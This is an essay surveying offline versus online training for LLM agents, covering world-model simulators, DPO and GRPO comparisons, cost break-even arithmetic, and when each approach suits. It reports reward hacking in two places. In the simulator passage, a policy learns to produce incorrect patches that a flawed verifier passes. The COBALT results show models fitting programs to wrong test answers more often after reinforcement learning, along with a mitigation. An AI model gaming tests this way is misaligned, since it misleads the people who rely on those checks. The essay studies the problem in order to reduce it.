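*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes simulators for seven kinds of environment, including terminals, software repositories and Android phones. The team trained them using more than 10 million real trajectories. In the team's experiments, adding simulated practice gave larger gains than training in real environments alone. One reason is that researchers can instruct the simulator to simulate a full disk during an installation or return incomplete search results, so the agent practises handling problems that rarely occur in real runs.

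The Qwen team states that the simulator is not meant to reduce costs. It replaces execution with a second language model, which generates every observation and reasons at length before each reply. For a shell command that takes half a second, the real sandbox is probably cheaper. A simulator makes more sense for systems that are slow, private or impossible to reset.

A simulator also needs access to the state it is simulating. To predict a test result, it needs the contents of every file that affects the test, including files the agent hasn't opened. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the full state may not fit in a prompt, so the simulator may lack the evidence it needs.

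When success is rare, a simulator with a small error rate can still give most of its rewards to failed attempts. Suppose 5% of an agent's patches are correct, and the simulator classifies both correct and incorrect patches accurately 90% of the time. Of every 1,000 patches, it passes 45 of the 50 correct ones and 95 of the 950 incorrect ones, so about two thirds of the rewards go to incorrect patches. Training then makes the policy better at producing incorrect patches that the simulator passes.

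Real executions can limit the harm from a simulator's errors. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) uses a language model as a simulator to predict the scores of machine-learning experiments, which are expensive to run. At every training step, the method also runs some experiments and fits a curve that converts predicted scores into real ones (*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026)). Because the curve never decreases, it can correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but it can't fix the order when the simulator ranks a bad solution above a good one. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* instead runs a few of the proposals that the simulator rates highest, where overestimates do the most harm, and adds the outcomes to the records that the simulator reads.

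### Comparisons with the same model and tasks

The cleanest comparison of offline, refreshed and online training concerns single answers. Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the DPO runs, they varied how often the model that generated the answers received new weights. They also ran online GRPO. The table's first two rows give accuracy on mathematics problems, and the last gives the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended instructions, as judged by GPT-4o.

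| Benchmark | Starting model | Offline DPO | Refreshed every 100 steps | Refreshed every 10 steps | Online DPO | Online GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 58.7 | 58.1 |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 39.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 32.0 | 39.4 | Not reported | 61.1 | 62.8 | 59.1 |

Offline training achieved 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500, 44% on NuminaMath and only 24% on AlpacaEval. Periodic refreshes recovered almost all of the remaining gain. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing at every step, within the error margins, but on open-ended instructions it was unstable.

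DPO spread quickly after 2023 because it requires no generation during training. Later studies found that it trailed PPO, but the two methods differ in both their loss and the freshness of their data, so either could explain the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues recount that versions of DPO did much better when they collected new pairs with the updated model. In their own experiment, at least on the tasks they tested, fresh data mattered more than the choice between the DPO and GRPO losses. Changing only the freshness of the data moved the score by several points on mathematics and by more than 20 on AlpacaEval, while online DPO and GRPO had similar final scores.

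For many-turn agents, the closest equivalent in the recent literature comes from Diao and colleagues' baselines. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on the same three tasks, either by imitating recorded expert trajectories or with online GRPO. The figures are percentages of tasks completed or questions answered correctly:

| Task | Most turns allowed | 1.5B, imitation | 1.5B, online GRPO | 3B, imitation | 3B, online GRPO |
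|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 50 | 90.6 | 72.8 | 94.5 | 89.1 |
| WebShop | 15 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| Search questions | 4 | 37.0 | 37.7 | 42.0 | 44.5 |

Imitation scored higher than online training on ALFWorld, the task with the most turns. ALFWorld has only six types of household task, so good demonstrations cover most of the situations an agent will meet, while a small model that starts with online training has to find successful sequences by itself. On WebShop, online training with GRPO scored about five points higher at both model sizes, though each evaluation round had only 128 episodes. The comparison isn't entirely fair to GRPO, because the demonstrations contain expert knowledge that GRPO didn't have. The comparison also tests plain imitation rather than the offline methods that learn from failures.

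SAPD's best 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 96.6% on ALFWorld, 59.4% on WebShop and 38.8% on search, above online GRPO on all three. It too had help that GRPO lacked, a teacher twice its size. With a teacher trained online, SAPD trailed GRPO on ALFWorld and WebShop.

*OffSeeker* makes the strongest claim for offline training, that online reinforcement learning "is not all you need" for research agents. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 trajectories and then trained it with DPO on 21,000 preference pairs. Their agent scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, compared with 25.5% for WebSailor-32B, an older and larger agent that had online training. But WebExplorer, an 8-billion-parameter agent that also had online training, scored 31.8%. These scores show that offline training can produce a competitive agent, but the agents differ in their data and training methods, so the comparison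 doesn't isolate what an online phase would have added.

### What fresh interaction adds

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (November 2026) examined which abilities online training improves. They gave a model the same histories before and after training and compared its next actions. They used multi-turn programming and the grid game FrozenLake, two tasks in which they could score single actions reliably.

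The trained model's advantage appeared after errors, not in its choice of actions in general. It chose the better action in 46.8% of programming states and 42.8% of FrozenLake states, but when the researchers inserted a wrong action just before the decision, it did better in 67.3% and 65.7% of states. It also finished the task more often from there, with success rates of 38.5% against 22.9% in programming and 51.3% against 38.6% in FrozenLake. With a tight limit on turns, its overall advantage shrank and sometimes reversed, presumably because recovery takes time.

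The same pattern appeared during training. In one run on programming tasks, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

Online training therefore seems to teach an agent to cope with its own mistakes. Recorded expert trajectories rarely show those mistakes, and methods that improve one decision at a time don't target what improved in Zhu and colleagues' runs. Their study didn't include an offline-trained model, so the results don't rule out teaching recovery from recordings. COBALT's histories contain failed programs from a similar model, which may be why its models kept improving for five turns beyond the longest training history.

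A policy can also keep most of its earlier skills without fresh interaction, as long as it trains on replies it wrote itself. Diao and colleagues trained a model on WebShop, then ALFWorld, then search. With imitation, its WebShop and ALFWorld scores had fallen to 2.3% and 7.8% by the end. With SAPD, which used recorded histories throughout, they were 50.8% and 90.5%.

### The break-even point

Suppose an online run takes 100 steps with 2,048 trajectories per step, and each trajectory costs \$1 to collect. The bill is

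$$100\times2{,}048\times\$1=\$204{,}800$$

At the same price per trajectory, a recorded set of 20,000 trajectories costs \$20,000, less than a tenth of the cost of the online run. Each refresh adds another \$20,000, so the tenth brings the total to \$220,000, which is more than the online run costs.

Training costs shrink the offline run's advantage. If each use of a trajectory in training costs another \$1, the online run costs \$409,600, and the offline run, with three passes over the recorded set, costs \$80,000. The online run is then about five times as expensive as the offline run, instead of ten times.

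The comparison is only valid if both runs reach the same quality. If the online run passes the offline model's final score at step 10, its trajectories have cost \$20,480 by then, and using the recordings has saved almost nothing. If offline training levels off below the target, as it levelled off below the online scores in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, no amount of spending on that fixed dataset will reach the target.

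A mixed plan is easier to justify, because the recorded set costs as much as 9.8 online steps and so pays for itself if it shortens the online run by at least ten. With 20 online steps after the offline stage, data collection costs \$20,000 + \$40,960 = \$60,960. That saves 70% compared with the full online run, provided the shorter run reaches the same score.

The price of a recorded set must also include the discarded attempts. *COBALT* collected 16 attempts at each of 5,853 problems, about 94,000 in total, and kept roughly 13,000 trajectories for Qwen3-8B. Much of that reduction was meant to keep the dataset small and varied. But if a team had to pay for seven attempts to get each useful one, 20,000 trajectories would cost \$140,000, and refreshing the set once would eliminate the saving.

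*OffSeeker* shows how easily the cost of collecting trajectories can be left out of a comparison. In a test of online GRPO, Zhou and colleagues spent about \$350 on search fees over 50 steps, each of which took 20 to 30 minutes. They list the corresponding fee for their offline agent as zero, although its trajectories also came from live web searches. At their price of \$1 per 1,000 searches and an average of 11.2 tool calls per question, 33,000 trajectories would cost about \$370 if every call were a search. That is about the same as the GRPO test, before counting rejected attempts or the calls to proprietary models that generated the data. However, others can now use the recorded trajectories without paying to collect them again. *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (2026), which applies offline training to mathematics, calls this "infer once, train many".

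### When each kind of training makes sense

The case for offline training is strongest when a fresh attempt is slow, expensive or impossible to undo. An agent that practises on a company's live accounts could cancel real orders, and better scheduling would not make that acceptable. In Diao and colleagues' tests, removing the environment saved the most time on the task with up to 50 turns and the least on the one with up to 4.

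The recorded trajectories have to be good, and the policy's behavior has to be close to the behavior they record. COBALT's data came from fine-tuned versions of its models, and training on that data improved the original models too. Anand and colleagues found that gains varied by model family, and they suspect that CodeLlama did poorly because its pre-training data differed from the recorded solutions. A company with years of scored logs from a similar agent is in a much better position to use offline training than one that would have to collect all its data first.

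Online training is worthwhile when the policy needs strategies that the recordings don't contain. Zhu and colleagues found that their online-trained models solved more tasks than the originals even when both could make many attempts, so online training did more than make existing successes more frequent. It also needs environments that reset quickly. Offline training saves little when the environment is a grid game or a small repository that restarts in a second.

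The reward has to be reliable too, because online training keeps searching for outputs the verifier rewards. In *COBALT*, Chen and colleagues gave models some tests with wrong expected answers and counted the cases where a model fitted its program to them. There were 229 cases with the original Qwen3-8B and 855 after reinforcement learning, which had taught the model to trust its feedback more. Adding recorded histories with deliberately wrong test results to the training data cut the number to 85. A team can easily inspect and edit recorded data in this way before training, so it is the safer choice when the team doubts its verifier.

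Fresh trajectories take more time and compute to collect on long tasks, but these tasks also give the policy more chances to leave the recorded histories and need the recovery skills that online training seems to improve. In ALFWorld, imitation can handle fifty turns when the tasks are repetitive and the demonstrations are good. For varied long tasks such as software repair, the evidence favours using recordings to get the agent to a reasonable success rate and using the remaining budget for fresh attempts.
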